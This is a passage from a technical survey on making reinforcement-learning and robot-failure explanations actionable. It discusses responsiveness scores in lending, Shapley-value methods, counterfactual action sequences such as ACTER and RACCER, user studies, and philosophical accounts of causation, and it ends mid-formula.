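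The hospital records are harder to use, because clinicians may have acted on signs that are not among the 47 recorded features. Schulte and Poupart show how much this can matter with an example from sport. Half of the players are healthy. Near the goal, a healthy player always shoots and scores half the time, while an injured player never shoots and would never score. A coach who cannot see injuries will find that half of all shots go in. But if the coach orders everyone near the goal to shoot, the chance of scoring is

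$$P(\text{score} \mid do(\text{shoot})) = \sum_{h} P(h)\,P(\text{score} \mid h, \text{shoot}) = \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0 = \tfrac14,$$

where $h$ is the player's health. The formula corrects for the hidden cause by averaging over it. As Schulte and Poupart point out, though, a learner in the coach's position does not have the data on health that the formula needs.

The cart's log contains no state in which the cart is close to the wall and the light is off. No statistical correction can recover what would happen in such a state, but a causal model can, because it specifies that the light has no effect on the cart's motion. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends replacing associations with the effects of interventions throughout reinforcement learning, from policy evaluation to feature selection. However, someone has to supply the causal model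 or run the experiments to find it. For a walker with 24 features, running the simulator is probably easier than drawing a correct causal diagram.

### Responsiveness scores in lending

The best measurements of how often feature lists fail to help come from lending. US lenders must give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, and many choose those reasons with SHAP or LIME. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) tested whether applicants could use the reasons to get a loan. In the paper, a feature is responsive if some feasible change to it alone would turn the rejection into an approval.

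Let $x$ be the applicant's features and $f$ the model that decides. The reachable set $R_j(x)$ contains every version of the applicant that could result from changing feature $j$, including any automatic side effects, such as an applicant growing older while building up years of account history. The responsiveness score is the share of these versions that the model approves:

$$\mu_j(x) = \frac{1}{|R_j(x)|} \sum_{x' \in R_j(x)} \mathbb{1}[f(x') = \text{approve}].$$

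In the worked example, the model rejects a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. Paying off loans could leave the applicant with two, one or none. The model would approve the applicant with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor leads to approval, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant cannot change it.

Cheon and colleagues trained models on three public lending datasets and listed up to four top features for each rejected applicant. With logistic regression on the HELOC (home equity line of credit) data, 92.7% of the LIME explanations and 77.3% of the SHAP explanations contained no responsive feature. A common remedy is to drop the features that nobody can change, but 70.3% of the SHAP explanations still contained no responsive feature after this was done.

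Part of this failure is due to the lending model, not SHAP or LIME. Of the rejected HELOC applicants, 22.2% could not have gained approval through any change, and another 36.8% would have had to change at least two features at once. No list of single features could have helped these 59%. It is fairer to judge SHAP and LIME on the remaining 41%. The table gives the share of applicants whom one change could help, then the share of explanations that included at least one responsive feature.

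| Dataset (logistic regression) | One change is enough | LIME | LIME, fixed features dropped | SHAP | SHAP, fixed features dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 41.0% | 7.3% | 23.2% | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| German credit | 74.2% | 8.3% | 40.6% | 0.0% | 34.9% |
| Give Me Credit | 72.4% | 34.5% | 44.0% | 53.2% | 66.9% |

On the HELOC data, SHAP gave a usable reason to about 55% of the people who could have used one, and dropping the fixed features raised this to about 72%. Dropping them helped on every dataset, and helped a great deal on the German data, but some people in each dataset who could have used a reason still didn't get one.

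In one of the paper's examples, a model approves applicants only if they are under 60 and have savings of at least 60,000. An applicant over 60 can save more, so savings pass any test of whether the applicant can change a feature. But the model will reject that applicant however much they save.

Even a responsive feature can mislead an applicant who does not know which way to change it, or by how much. One applicant, who was using 99% of their available credit, would have been approved at 66% but not at 55%. Another earned 4,100 a month, and the only change in income that could have brought approval was a drop of at least 581.

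### What carries over to robots

The lending results are good evidence that features can be changeable and still be poor choices to change. The percentages depend on the datasets and models, so they do not predict how often an explanation of a walker would fail.

In lending, the counterpart to the supercritical state is an applicant whom no change can help. Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding the list of reasons from such applicants and notifying the model's developers or regulators. Similarly, for a robot that can no longer avoid falling, every feature would score zero, so a useful explanation would report that the fall is unavoidable.

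The score can be adapted to a machine that is in danger but can still escape. If the cart at gap 6 and speed 3 holds its speed for two steps, it ends in a risky state. Of the other eight sequences of two actions, three end at a lower speed and are all safe, and three end at a higher speed and are all risky. Speed therefore scores 1/2 if all speed changes count and 1 if only reductions count. Covering the light while holding the speed scores 0.

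A walker has too many possible action sequences to try them all, but a sample is enough. *Responsiveness Verification* (2025) shows that if one samples more than $\log\alpha / \log(1-\tau)$ feasible changes and none works, one can conclude that less than a share $\tau$ of all feasible changes would work, with a probability $\alpha$ of being wrong. For $\tau = 1\%$ and $\alpha = 5\%$, this takes 299 simulated runs.

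The main difference is that a loan applicant needs to change a model's output, while a robot needs to stay upright. Changing the inputs can change the output without making the applicant more likely to repay. A robot's responsiveness score therefore has to come from simulated or real outcomes. Suppose someone instead computed it with the classifier fitted to speed, gap and light. At gap 1 and speed 3, covering the light would change the prediction from risky to safe, but the cart would still hit the wall.

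Robot features also rarely change one at a time. An applicant can find a guarantor without altering anything else on the form, but to have a larger gap after two steps than a constant speed would leave, the cart's driver must also have slowed down at some point. Cheon and colleagues include such side effects in their formula. In their experiments these are simple rules about a few features, but for a walker they would have to cover all of the robot's physics.

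### Attribution restricted to controllable factors

*On Understanding the Influence of Controllable Factors with a Feature Attribution Algorithm* (Kovvuri, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presents CAFA, a method that builds controllability into the attribution. The user sorts the features into controllable and uncontrollable. CAFA makes altered copies of the case as LIME does, but varies only the controllable features. It then trains a second model on the copies and averages the SHAP scores over them. The uncontrollable features never vary, so they all score zero, but the original model can still use them for its predictions.

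In tests on one lung cancer patient and one breast cancer patient, CAFA's scores for the controllable features correlated at 0.96 and 0.99 with ordinary SHAP scores. Kovvuri and colleagues take this as a sign that CAFA keeps the good properties of SHAP. But for these two patients, the result was also close to that of running SHAP and removing the uncontrollable features. Much the same remedy left 70.3% of the HELOC explanations without a responsive feature.

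The result also depends on which features the user classes as controllable. Kovvuri and colleagues included tumour size, which a surgeon can change by removing the tumour, but they also included the side of the body on which a lung cancer occurred, which nobody can change.

They also applied CAFA to 3,936 daily regional records from the COVID-19 pandemic in the United Kingdom. A classifier predicted with 94.4% accuracy whether the virus's reproduction rate was above or below 1. SHAP ranked the number of daily infections among the five most important features. CAFA gave it a score of zero, and its five highest-scoring features were all restrictions, led by those on cafes, restaurants and pubs. The researchers concluded that these were the most effective measures.

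Governments can control such restrictions, but that doesn't show that the restrictions lower the reproduction rate. Governments tended to impose several at once, and to do so because infections were rising. The reproduction rate could therefore have fallen after a restriction because of another measure introduced that week, or because people had already become more careful. CAFA identifies the controllable features that the classifier relies on, but like $g$, it doesn't show what would happen if someone changed them.

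### Shapley values for reinforcement learning

The most developed feature explanations for reinforcement learning use Shapley values, which are the basis of SHAP and average each feature's contribution over the orders in which features can be added. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) presents a framework called SVERL, which separates three things these values can explain: what the controller does, the return it gets as a result, and the return someone would predict.

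One example is a car that follows road signs showing a direction and a distance. At the first junction, the sign points right and the car turns right. Direction and distance each get 0.25 of the credit for the choice, because the car can work out where it is from either one. Neither gets any credit for the expected return, since both turns lead to the destination by equally long routes. At the second junction, a wrong turn would take the car off the map. The expected return there is 9 if the car can read the sign and 4 if it cannot, so each feature gets 2.5.

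SVERL computes each feature's credit for the return by hiding features from the controller in the state being explained and calculating how much worse the controller would do. This measures the value of knowing a feature, such as a car's speed, but an engineer looking for something to adjust needs to know the effect of changing it.

The cart's warning light shows that both can matter. Suppose a simple controller holds the cart's speed until the light comes on and then brakes. From a gap of 5 and a speed of 2, the cart rolls to a gap of 1, brakes and stops at the wall. With the light covered, it rolls into the wall. The light is therefore valuable to this controller as information, and a SVERL-style analysis would rightly give it credit. The earlier finding that covering the light changes nothing concerned whether the cart can still stop, which does not depend on which inputs its controller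 uses. An engineer deciding which sensors need a backup would want the credit for information, but it does not help anyone work out how to get the cart out of danger.

Beechey and colleagues write that Shapley values "do not reveal causal mechanisms" and advise treating a causal reading as a hypothesis to test. In the game Minesweeper, for example, unopened squares that hid mines had negative credit for the return. A possible explanation is that seeing those squares unopened makes the player more likely to open them. Beechey and colleagues tested this with a separate calculation for the player's choices, and the result supported it.

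Other recent work mostly reduces the computation needed for Shapley values or applies them to larger problems. An exact calculation uses every subset of the features, which is about 17 million subsets per state for the walker's 24 features. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, instead train a neural network to estimate the values for all states at once, and they can update it as the controller learns. *ReShap* (2026) works with controllers with many inputs and several actions, and it also attributes their decisions to the state features they observe. Neither method estimates what would happen if someone changed a feature in the world.

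*Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) brings interventions into the calculation. It explains the movements of a robot arm that pushes and pulls a lever, using both ordinary SHAP and a causal version that replaces conditioning on a feature's value with an intervention that sets it (the *do* operator). The causal version also credits a feature for its effects on other features. While the arm was pushing the lever, ordinary SHAP gave more credit to the distances between the gripper and the lever, and causal SHAP gave more to the joint angles, which determine those distances. The motors act on the joints directly, so in this case the causal scores favoured the features that are easiest to change.

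That shift partly reflects the order of features that Causal SHAP requires, which the researchers wrote by hand with the joints near the top. The software also forced them to include links that they knew or suspected to be wrong, such as one from the joint angles to the opening of the gripper. They judged the explanations themselves, on three moments from the arm's test runs. Since the output was the arm's next movement, the scores show why the controller moved the arm as it did, but not whether a different joint angle would have made the arm safer.

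## Explanations that name actions, and how people used them

A list of actionable features doesn't tell a person how to change them. In *ACTER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2024) argue that an explanation of a failure should include this information. In their example, a car on a motorway hits another car, and would have avoided the crash in either neighbouring lane. An explanation based on the state could therefore be "be in another lane". But a third car occupied the left lane, so only the right lane was open. To find this out, someone has to look at what the car could have done in the moments before the crash.

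Davoodi and Komeili's reachable set would leave out the blocked lane, but their method returns weights rather than actions. A driver could learn from the weights that a position further right is safer, but could not learn when the car would have had to start moving over.

ACTER instead returns a counterfactual action sequence, which is an alternative series of past actions that would have avoided the failure.

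### How ACTER searches for a way out

The user first supplies a failure function $F$, where $F(s) = 1$ if the state $s$ counts as a failure and 0 otherwise. A developer might count only crashes, while a passenger might also count driving too fast. When a run fails at step $n$, the program goes back $k$ steps and looks for a sequence $A^*$ to replace the $k$ actions $A$ that the controller took. For the car, $k$ was 5, but Gajcin and Dusparic suggest that it might have to cover months or years for a medical treatment.

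They judge a replacement sequence by five properties:

1. Validity: if the program replays the episode with the same traffic, $A^*$ ends in a state that is not a failure.
2. Proximity: $A^*$ stays close to $A$. If the actions come from a fixed menu, this is the share of actions that differ. If they are continuous, it is the average size of the difference.
3. Sparsity: $A^*$ changes as few actions as possible.
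4. Stochastic uncertainty: despite its name, this is the probability that $A^*$ still avoids the failure when other things vary, such as the behaviour of the other drivers, so a higher value is better.
5. Recency: the changes come late in the sequence, because people who wonder how an accident could have gone differently tend to change the most recent events.

The recency score is

$$R(A, A^*) = \frac{2}{k(k+1)} \sum_{i=1}^{k} i \cdot \mathbb{1}[a_{n-i} \neq a^*_{n-i}],$$

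and lower is better. With $k = 5$, changing the last action before the crash costs 1/15 and changing the fifth-last costs 5/15. (The paper prints the formula without the factor $i$, which would make every change cost the same. But the average scores it reports for single changes range from 0.09 to 0.31, which fits only the version above.)

At each step the car can accelerate, brake, move one lane over in either direction, or carry on as it is, which makes five actions. With a fixed set of actions like this, proximity is sparsity divided by $k$, so two of the five properties measure the same thing.

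The properties can also conflict, since a sequence that changes more actions may be more reliable. ACTER therefore uses NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm that does not require the user to weigh the properties against each other. For the car, it starts with 50 slightly altered copies of the failed sequence, then combines and mutates them over five generations. Sequences must be valid, and among those that are, the algorithm favours the ones that no other sequence matches or beats on every remaining property. If there are too many, it keeps those that differ most from the rest. The user may then be able to choose, for example, between slowing down and changing lanes.

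Gajcin and Dusparic ran a trained controller for 1,000 episodes, and it crashed in 247 of them. ACTER found changes to the controller's past actions that would have avoided 89% of the crashes. The comparison methods each picked one important past action and tried random replacements for it. The best of them, which picked moments when the controller's choice of action was uncertain, found replacements that would have avoided 53%. ACTER had an advantage because it could change several actions, although on average it changed only 1.5 of the five.

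In the other 11% of crashes, either the search missed a way to avoid the crash or there was none. Five actions over five steps give only 3,125 sequences, so a program could try them all to find out which. If none worked, the car was already in something like a supercritical state five steps before the crash, at least with the traffic as it was, and the engineer would have to look at earlier steps.

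### A way out that only postpones the crash

A weakness of ACTER's definition of validity is that it checks only the state at the end of the sequence. Suppose the cart from the earlier example, with a gap of 6 and a speed of 3, accelerates twice and hits the wall. Five of the other eight two-action sequences would have avoided a crash at that step.

| Alternative actions | Gap and speed at the end | Actions changed | Can the cart still stop? |
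|---|---|---|---|
| Brake, accelerate | 1, 3 | 1 | No |
| Hold, hold | 0, 3 | 2 | No |
| Hold, brake | 1, 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Brake, hold | 2, 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Brake, brake | 3, 1 | 2 | Yes |

All five sequences are valid, and they are equally certain because nothing about the cart is random. "Brake, accelerate" has the best sparsity, proximity and recency, so it would be recommended over the other four. The cart would then hit the wall one step later.

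The user can fix this by choosing a failure function that equals 1 in every risky state, not just in fatal ones. Only the last three sequences in the table would then be valid. Davoodi and Komeili's graph already labels the risky states, so the two methods could be combined, with ACTER finding actions that avoid those states. Without such a fix, ACTER may have only delayed the crash in some of the 89%.

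### What 60 people learned from the sequences

Gajcin and Dusparic recruited 60 people online, split them into two groups, and showed everyone ten crashes with explanations. One group saw ACTER's alternative sequence, while the other saw which past action to change but not what the car should have done instead. Both groups then saw new crashes without explanations and had to pick the action to change and find a way to prevent the crash. The results cover nine crashes, each with only one alternative sequence that would have prevented it.

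| | Saw the alternative actions | Saw only which action to change |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the right action | 42.59% | 42.22% |
| Corrected the failure | 17.03% | 18.5% |

Neither difference was significant. The first result is not very surprising, since both kinds of explanation identified the action to change. The second is more disappointing, because only the ACTER group had seen examples of what to do instead.

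The people who saw ACTER's sequences nevertheless rated them more useful, detailed and actionable, and were more confident that they understood the car. Gajcin and Dusparic call this false confidence worrying, because it could lead people to rely on a system they do not really understand.

The study tested whether people could apply what they had learned from ten crashes to new ones. It didn't test whether a sequence helps someone fix the crash it was made for, which is its more obvious use. Every group received explanations, so it is unclear whether either kind taught people anything. Neither group saw a list of state features, so the study doesn't show whether actions are better than features. Gajcin and Dusparic suspect that the task was too complex for non-experts, and they hope to repeat the study with people who know reinforcement learning.

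### Looking ahead instead of back

Gajcin and Dusparic's earlier method, *RACCER* (2023), explains a controller's choice rather than a failure. When the controller takes one action and the user expected another, RACCER searches for a short sequence of future actions that leads to a state in which the controller would do what the user expected. It builds a tree of possible futures and scores each sequence by its length, how likely the controller is to take those actions, and how reliably the sequence leads to the expected choice.

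The likelihood matters because an explanation can otherwise describe something that never happens. For example, it may be true that a game-playing program would have gone to the door if it had picked up the red key first. But if the program always prefers the blue key, this explains little about how it behaves.

Gajcin and Dusparic tested RACCER in a small game in which the player has to shoot a dragon, with trees and walls in the way. They compared it with GANterfactual-RL, a neural network that alters the state directly and takes no account of actions. About a quarter of the network's altered states were impossible under the rules of the game, and the player would have made the expected choice in only 58% of them. All of RACCER's states were possible and led to the expected choice. However, RACCER returned an answer for only 75% of requests. Most of the others were for actions that a well-trained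 player would never take.

In a study with 121 people, those who saw RACCER's explanations correctly predicted the player's next action 76.19% of the time, significantly more often than those who saw the network's explanations (70.94%). When participants had to choose which of two players suited a given goal, the RACCER group was right 53.17% of the time and the other group 58.62%. This difference was not significant, and both results are close to the 50% expected from guessing.

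The RACCER study is the more encouraging of the two. Its result supports restricting explanations to states that the machine can reach, which Davoodi and Komeili also do. It is not evidence that naming actions helps, because participants saw only the alternative states, not the actions RACCER used to find them.

### Small changes to continuous actions

An insulin pump or a rocket engine has a continuous range of settings instead of a menu of actions. For such systems, Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, look for the smallest change to a series of actions that would have earned a higher total reward. If $a_i$ are the original actions and $a'_i$ the alternatives, the size of the change is

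$$D = \sum_i \frac{|a_i - a'_i|}{|a_i| + \delta},$$

where $\delta$ is a positive number that prevents division by zero.

In their main example, a controller adjusts a diabetic patient's insulin every three minutes for an hour and earns a reward of 12.8 for keeping blood glucose near the target range. An alternative series of doses with $D = 1.13$ would have earned 13.7. The alternative series also follows a rule a doctor might set, to inject 0.03 units whenever glucose is below 100 mg/dL.

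ACTER starts a new search for each failure. Dong and colleagues instead train a second policy to maximize the total reward minus a multiple of $D$, and this policy can then propose alternatives for many runs. The penalty for $D$ comes only at the end of each run, and Dong acknowledges in an AIhub article, *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025), that this may give the policy too little feedback when runs are long.

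On the lunar lander, the method found a better alternative for 81% of the test runs, compared with 61% for rerunning the original controller. These figures are not comparable with ACTER's 89%, because an alternative here only has to earn a higher reward, not prevent a crash. When the researchers required the engines to stay off whenever the craft's sideways speed was low, the method's success rate fell to 31%. The work did not include a user study.

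The formula for $D$ may also favour the wrong kind of change. It divides by the size of the original action, so $D$ is small for a slight adjustment to an engine that is already firing, but if $\delta$ is small, $D$ is very large for firing an engine when everything was off. If a lander crashed because it did not fire at all, the most natural correction would have one of the largest values of $D$.

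Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, let the user describe the alternative in words. Their system uses language models to turn a request such as "What if the controller had been more conservative?" into a new series of actions. It does this with the rule

$$a_t^{\text{new}} = a_{t-1}^{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(a_t - a_{t-1}^{\text{new}}),$$

where a conservative alternative has $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and an aggressive one has $\alpha$ above 1. If a controller raised a pump's voltage from 2 to 6 and kept it there, the conservative version with $\alpha = 0.5$ would go from 2 to 4 and then to 5. The system then simulates the result, which for the test problem is the water level in four connected tanks. A person can picture "raise the voltage more gently" far more easily than a list of voltages. But this approach starts from the user's idea of what to change, so it can test a suspected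 remedy but does not search for one.

### The machine's actions and the bystander's

In all of these methods, the actions are ones the machine takes. This suits an engineer who can retrain the controller or a driver who can take the wheel. But someone standing next to a stuck robot usually cannot control its motors, and can only do things like move an object, clear a path or finish the job by hand. For that person, other features are actionable, such as how slippery the floor is.

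Singh and colleagues designed their reverse world model, which shows how the surroundings should have looked, for people in this position. They trained a simulated robot to make coffee from a fictional recipe in a kitchen that never changed, then altered the kitchen, which made the robot fail. Participants had to work out what had changed by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

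| Change to the kitchen | Correct with the images | Correct without them |
|---|---|---|
| Moved an essential object | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Removed an essential object | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| Obstructed an essential object | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Removed a non-essential object | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% |

These are large differences, and the 37 people who saw the images took no longer than the 33 who did not. But the task suited the images very well, because people who could see both the actual kitchen and the one the robot expected mainly had to spot the difference.

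Explanations may be most needed in the hardest case, where the robot had come to depend on an object that the recipe didn't require. Common sense wouldn't suggest this, and even with the images, only about a quarter of the participants worked it out.

No participant in the study tried to get the robot working again. Singh and colleagues write that their explanations could help people correct a robot by changing its surroundings, but that they did not study this directly.

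*Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR* (2025) describes a trial with a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that steered by lidar. For a given action, such as driving backwards, the program suggested obstacles that should make the robot choose it. The researchers then put a cardboard box in the position of one suggested obstacle and recorded the robot's path and actions.

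Suggesting obstacles to place turns lidar readings into something people can act on. Putting down a box is easier to picture than a change to a single reading, and it changes several readings at once. It is harder to predict how the robot will respond. One suggestion was to place more obstacles in front of the robot to make it drive forwards, which even the researchers found illogical.

People who try to help without understanding the problem can make it worse. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) reports on a coffee-making robot that members of the public used without supervision. Errors occurred in 25 of 39 interactions, some because people had tried to help in the wrong way. The robot could not recognise the help, and people did not realise their mistake, so they blamed the robot. Some also mistook intended behaviour, such as the robot's tight grip on the cups, for an error.

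### What helps a person get a robot going again

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, studied what an explanation should contain if the person who reads it has to fix the problem. They simulated a Fetch robot, which has one arm on a wheeled base, carrying objects from a dining table to a kitchen counter. It could fail for six reasons, and each had its own remedy. The five groups of participants received different explanations. For an object that the robot could not see, these were:

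| Group | Explanation |
|---|---|
| None | No explanation |
| Failed action | The robot could not find the object |
| Failed action and context | The same, because the object is hidden from view |
| Failed action and history | The robot finished scanning but could not find the object |
| Failed action, context and history | The robot finished scanning but could not find the object, because it is hidden from view |

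Das and colleagues recruited 80 people. Each participant first diagnosed six failures without help, then twelve more with their group's explanations, choosing a cause and a solution each time. The researchers excluded ten people who made no mistakes in the first part, since the study was about non-experts. They then compared how much each group improved.

Explanations with context improved people's ability to identify the cause significantly more than explanations that gave only the robot's actions, and also more than no explanation. Context also helped people choose the solution significantly more than no explanation did, but the paper does not report a significant advantage over naming the failed action. *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020), an earlier study by the same group, found that context improved people's choice of solution compared with both alternatives. The two studies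 make it likely that context helps people choose a solution, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because the later study had only 13 to 15 people per group.

These explanations name the action that the robot failed to carry out, not one that would solve the problem, so this result does not show that naming actions is unhelpful. Context describes the state of the surroundings, much as a state feature does. "Hidden from view" is useful because a person can picture moving whatever is in the way, so it is actionable for the person, although it may not be for the robot.

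Das and colleagues also trained a neural network to write the fullest kind of explanation. They tested it with 41 people on failures in an office that the network had not seen in training. Participants who read its explanations identified causes significantly better than those who had none. The improvement in identifying solutions fell just short of significance.

Participants in these studies chose solutions on a screen, but in *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues, 2023), 55 people worked next to a real Baxter robot that was putting household items on a shelf. When the robot failed, it asked for help by naming an action for the person to take. The short version of its explanation gave only the failure and a request, such as "Place it for me". The medium version added the reason for the failure. The full version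 also mentioned what the robot had just done successfully and made the request more specific.

The explanation mattered more for some failures than for others. When the robot could not pick up an object, everyone handed it over, whichever version of the explanation they heard. But when the robot could not reach the right shelf, many people who heard the short version put the object on the wrong one. They understood that the robot needed them to place the object, but not where. After four rounds with the same kind of explanation, 2 of 11 people chose the right shelf with the short version, 4 of 11 with the medium version and 8 of 11 with the full one.

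An instruction to act can therefore fail because it leaves out a detail. In the full version, the robot asked for the object to go to "the shelf location that is out of my reach", and specifying the location may have helped as much as giving the reason. The study cannot separate the two effects because the wording of the request changed along with the amount of explanation.

The medium-length explanation had the lowest success rate in the first round, when an object was too heavy for the robot to carry. Six of the 11 people who heard it helped successfully, compared with 9 of 11 who heard the short version and 32 of 33 who heard the full one. Only the difference between the medium and full versions was significant, and by the fourth round nearly everyone succeeded.

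People may also remember a reason such as "that shelf is out of reach" and reuse it when the same problem comes up again. One group heard the full explanation in the first round and the short version after that. In the fourth round, 7 of its 11 members chose the right shelf, nearly as many as in the group that heard the full explanation every time. The groups are too small to be sure of this effect.

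### Robot-failure explanations in 2025 and 2026

Recent systems use language models to diagnose a robot's failure and suggest a remedy. *RAIDER* (2025) presents one that runs a series of checks on the robot and its surroundings. The system's explanations were correct in 88.83% of cases, and nearly half of the errors occurred because it had not run all the necessary checks.

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) describes a robot that explains what went wrong and suggests how its user could move it to recover. In simulated tests, it correctly explained every failure to locate an object and gave a correct recovery suggestion in 78% of cases. These suggestions are close to what Gajcin and Dusparic ask for because they name actions the person can carry out. The researchers leave a user study to future work.

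According to *Which Hand Was Late?* (2026), systems that diagnose robot failures from images are usually scored by a classifier or by how closely their answers match a reference text. An answer such as "the robot can't place the object" might score well on these measures even if a person who read it would still reach for the wrong shelf.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) includes people, and it combines features with actions. Its robot arm identifies a feature that its training left unclear, names it, and asks the person to demonstrate the task. The study compares this with asking for a demonstration without giving a reason. The feature only has to show the person what to pay attention to during the demonstration, so they do not need to be able to adjust it in the moment.

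### The costs of action sequences

ACTER has to return to an earlier moment and replay it with the same traffic, which normally requires a simulator. Gajcin and Dusparic suggest that a model built from recorded data could replace the simulator. Such a model of patients in intensive care would be hard to check.

Even with a simulator, the search can be slow. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) applied three versions of RACCER to a simulated bike-sharing scheme with five stations in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*. Each explanation took between 35 and 191 seconds, and they had to modify the simulator so that it could return to earlier states. That may be fast enough for an engineer looking for a fault, but not for an operator who has to react. Gajcin (2025) also reports in *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* that the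 approach works poorly when there are many possible actions.

A simpler version might need only a log. If each edge in Davoodi and Komeili's graph also stored the action the machine took, a program could look up a recorded path from a state near the current one to a safe state and list the actions along it. This would need no simulator, but it could find only escapes already in the log.

A sequence of actions can also be harder to understand than a feature. "Slow down, then move right" is easy to follow because the car has only five actions, each with a name. Dong and colleagues compute alternatives for the lander that are 20 steps long, with two engine settings per step, so a complete explanation would list 40 numbers. For the walking robot, an explanation covering five steps would list 20 motor commands. An engineer would learn more from "swing the front hip more slowly", which names a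 feature and the direction to change it.

The replacement sequence may also work only in the episode it came from. On the motorway, ACTER's sequences avoided a crash about 85% of the time when the other drivers behaved differently. In the second test, the controller had to grow a tomato plant in changing weather and let it die in 62 runs. ACTER found actions that would have saved it in all 62, but the reported chance that the same actions would work in other weather was 0.0.

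Gajcin and Dusparic note that the plant often died because the controller had not harvested it in time. An exact schedule of watering and harvesting fits only one summer, but the rule "harvest the plant when it is ripe" applies in any weather. This rule depends on a state feature, the plant's ripeness.

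## Whether a useful explanation must offer something to act on

A grower can use ripeness to decide when to harvest a plant without having to change how ripe the fruit is. Davoodi and Komeili's criterion does not allow for this use of a feature. They make someone's ability to change the feature a condition "for the explanation to be useful for the human user", which amounts to saying that a feature is useful only if someone can change it.

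### The case for leaving fixed features out

People who ask about risk usually want to prevent harm, and their time is limited. If an explanation ranked all ten of the walker's lidar readings above its hip angle, an engineer would have to go through them all before reaching a feature that suggests a remedy. In Cheon and colleagues' lending experiments, dropping the features that applicants couldn't change gave more applicants a reason they could act on.

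A mixed list can also lead operators to correct the wrong thing. An operator who reads that a falling robot is tilting may try to push it upright, when the fault is in how its hip swings.

People seem to look for something to act on without being prompted. *Event Controllability in Counterfactual Thinking* (Girotto, Legrenzi and Rizzo, 1991) uses a story about a man who got home too late to save his wife. Most of the things that delayed him were beyond his control, but he had also chosen to stop for a drink. Readers who were asked to imagine a better ending mostly imagined that he hadn't stopped for the drink.

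### Causes as handles

One could defend the criterion with the stronger claim that something nobody can change is not a cause at all. Several philosophers have held views close to this, though Davoodi and Komeili cite no philosophers.

In *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940), R. G. Collingwood described a sense of "cause" that belongs to practical sciences such as medicine, in which the cause of an event is the handle by which people can produce or prevent it. Different people can therefore rightly name different causes for the same event. In his example, a car skids on a bend and overturns. For the driver, the cause is taking the bend too fast. For the county surveyor, it is the surface or slope of the road, and for the manufacturer, it is a design that put the car's weight too high.

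Georg Henrik von Wright gave a more formal version in *Explanation and Understanding* (1971). On his account, $p$ is a cause of $q$ if we could bring about $q$ by doing $p$, or prevent $q$ by suppressing $p$. The eruption of Vesuvius is an obvious difficulty, because it destroyed Pompeii but nobody can make a volcano erupt. Von Wright replied that an eruption consists of smaller events, such as stones falling on people, and that people can make stones fall.

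In *Causation as a Secondary Quality* (1993), Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed that $A$ causes $B$ if bringing about $A$ would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about $B$. They compared causation to colour, which philosophers often define by how things look to a normal observer. Earthquakes are a problem for this theory because people can't control the movements of the Earth's crust that cause them. Menzies and Price answered that these movements resemble situations people can control, such as the models seismologists build.

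James Woodward objected that a model may differ from the real thing in ways that matter, and that telling whether it does requires causal knowledge. His account in *Making Things Happen* (2003) still links causes to change but does not require a human agent. An intervention on $X$ is, roughly, a change in $X$ that comes from outside and can affect $Y$ only through $X$. An intervention can be a natural process, and it need not be something a human could carry out. The Moon causes the tides because the tides would be different if the Moon were elsewhere, though nobody can move it.

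Woodward's account seems better for machines. If a drone would have stayed up in a weaker wind, the wind helped cause the crash, and a true explanation can include it. Davoodi and Komeili's claim is about usefulness, so this does not refute it. But anyone who holds that an explanation is useful only if it offers something to act on has to show that knowing about causes nobody can change is of no use to anyone.

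The older theories are also stricter than the criterion in one respect, because they count something as a cause only if acting on it can produce or prevent the effect. The cart's warning light is easy to cover, so it counts as actionable, but covering it does not prevent a crash, so Collingwood would not have called it a cause.

### Deciding to wait or stay away

The drone from the discussion of controllability shows how a fixed feature can be useful. Suppose its rotors can push sideways with a strength of at most 1, in the same units as the wind. To hover in place, the rotors must cancel the wind exactly, so the drone can hover only while the wind is at most 1.

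In a wind of 1.5, the drone will drift whatever the pilot does. But the gust decays as $1.5\,e^{-0.1t}$, so it falls to 1 after $\ln(1.5)/0.1 \approx 4.1$ units of time. A pilot who knows this can wait before taking off. A list of only actionable features would leave out the wind, which the pilot needs to know about to make this decision.

It seems clearer to say that the pilot responds to the wind by waiting than to say that the pilot changes it. A defender could reply that waiting changes the wind that the drone meets, which makes the wind actionable. If so, the friction of a factory floor is actionable too, because someone could send the robot to another building, and hardly any feature would fail the test. Preventing harm requires some possible response, but the response need not change the feature that the explanation names.

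Research that judges explanations by what users do with them supports this broader view of action. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, interviewed 14 people who work or study in education and medicine. They listed 12 categories of information that the participants relied on and linked them to the actions that followed.

### Attribution patterns as a warning

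A measurement can signal danger even when nobody would want to adjust it. In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied driving programs that turn images from six cameras directly into a planned path. They first worked out which parts of the images each plan depended on. They counted a part as important if the program planned much the same path when given little else, and a different path when that part was missing.

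They then measured how concentrated this dependence was, on the idea that a plan resting on a small patch of one image is fragile. One of their three measures is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

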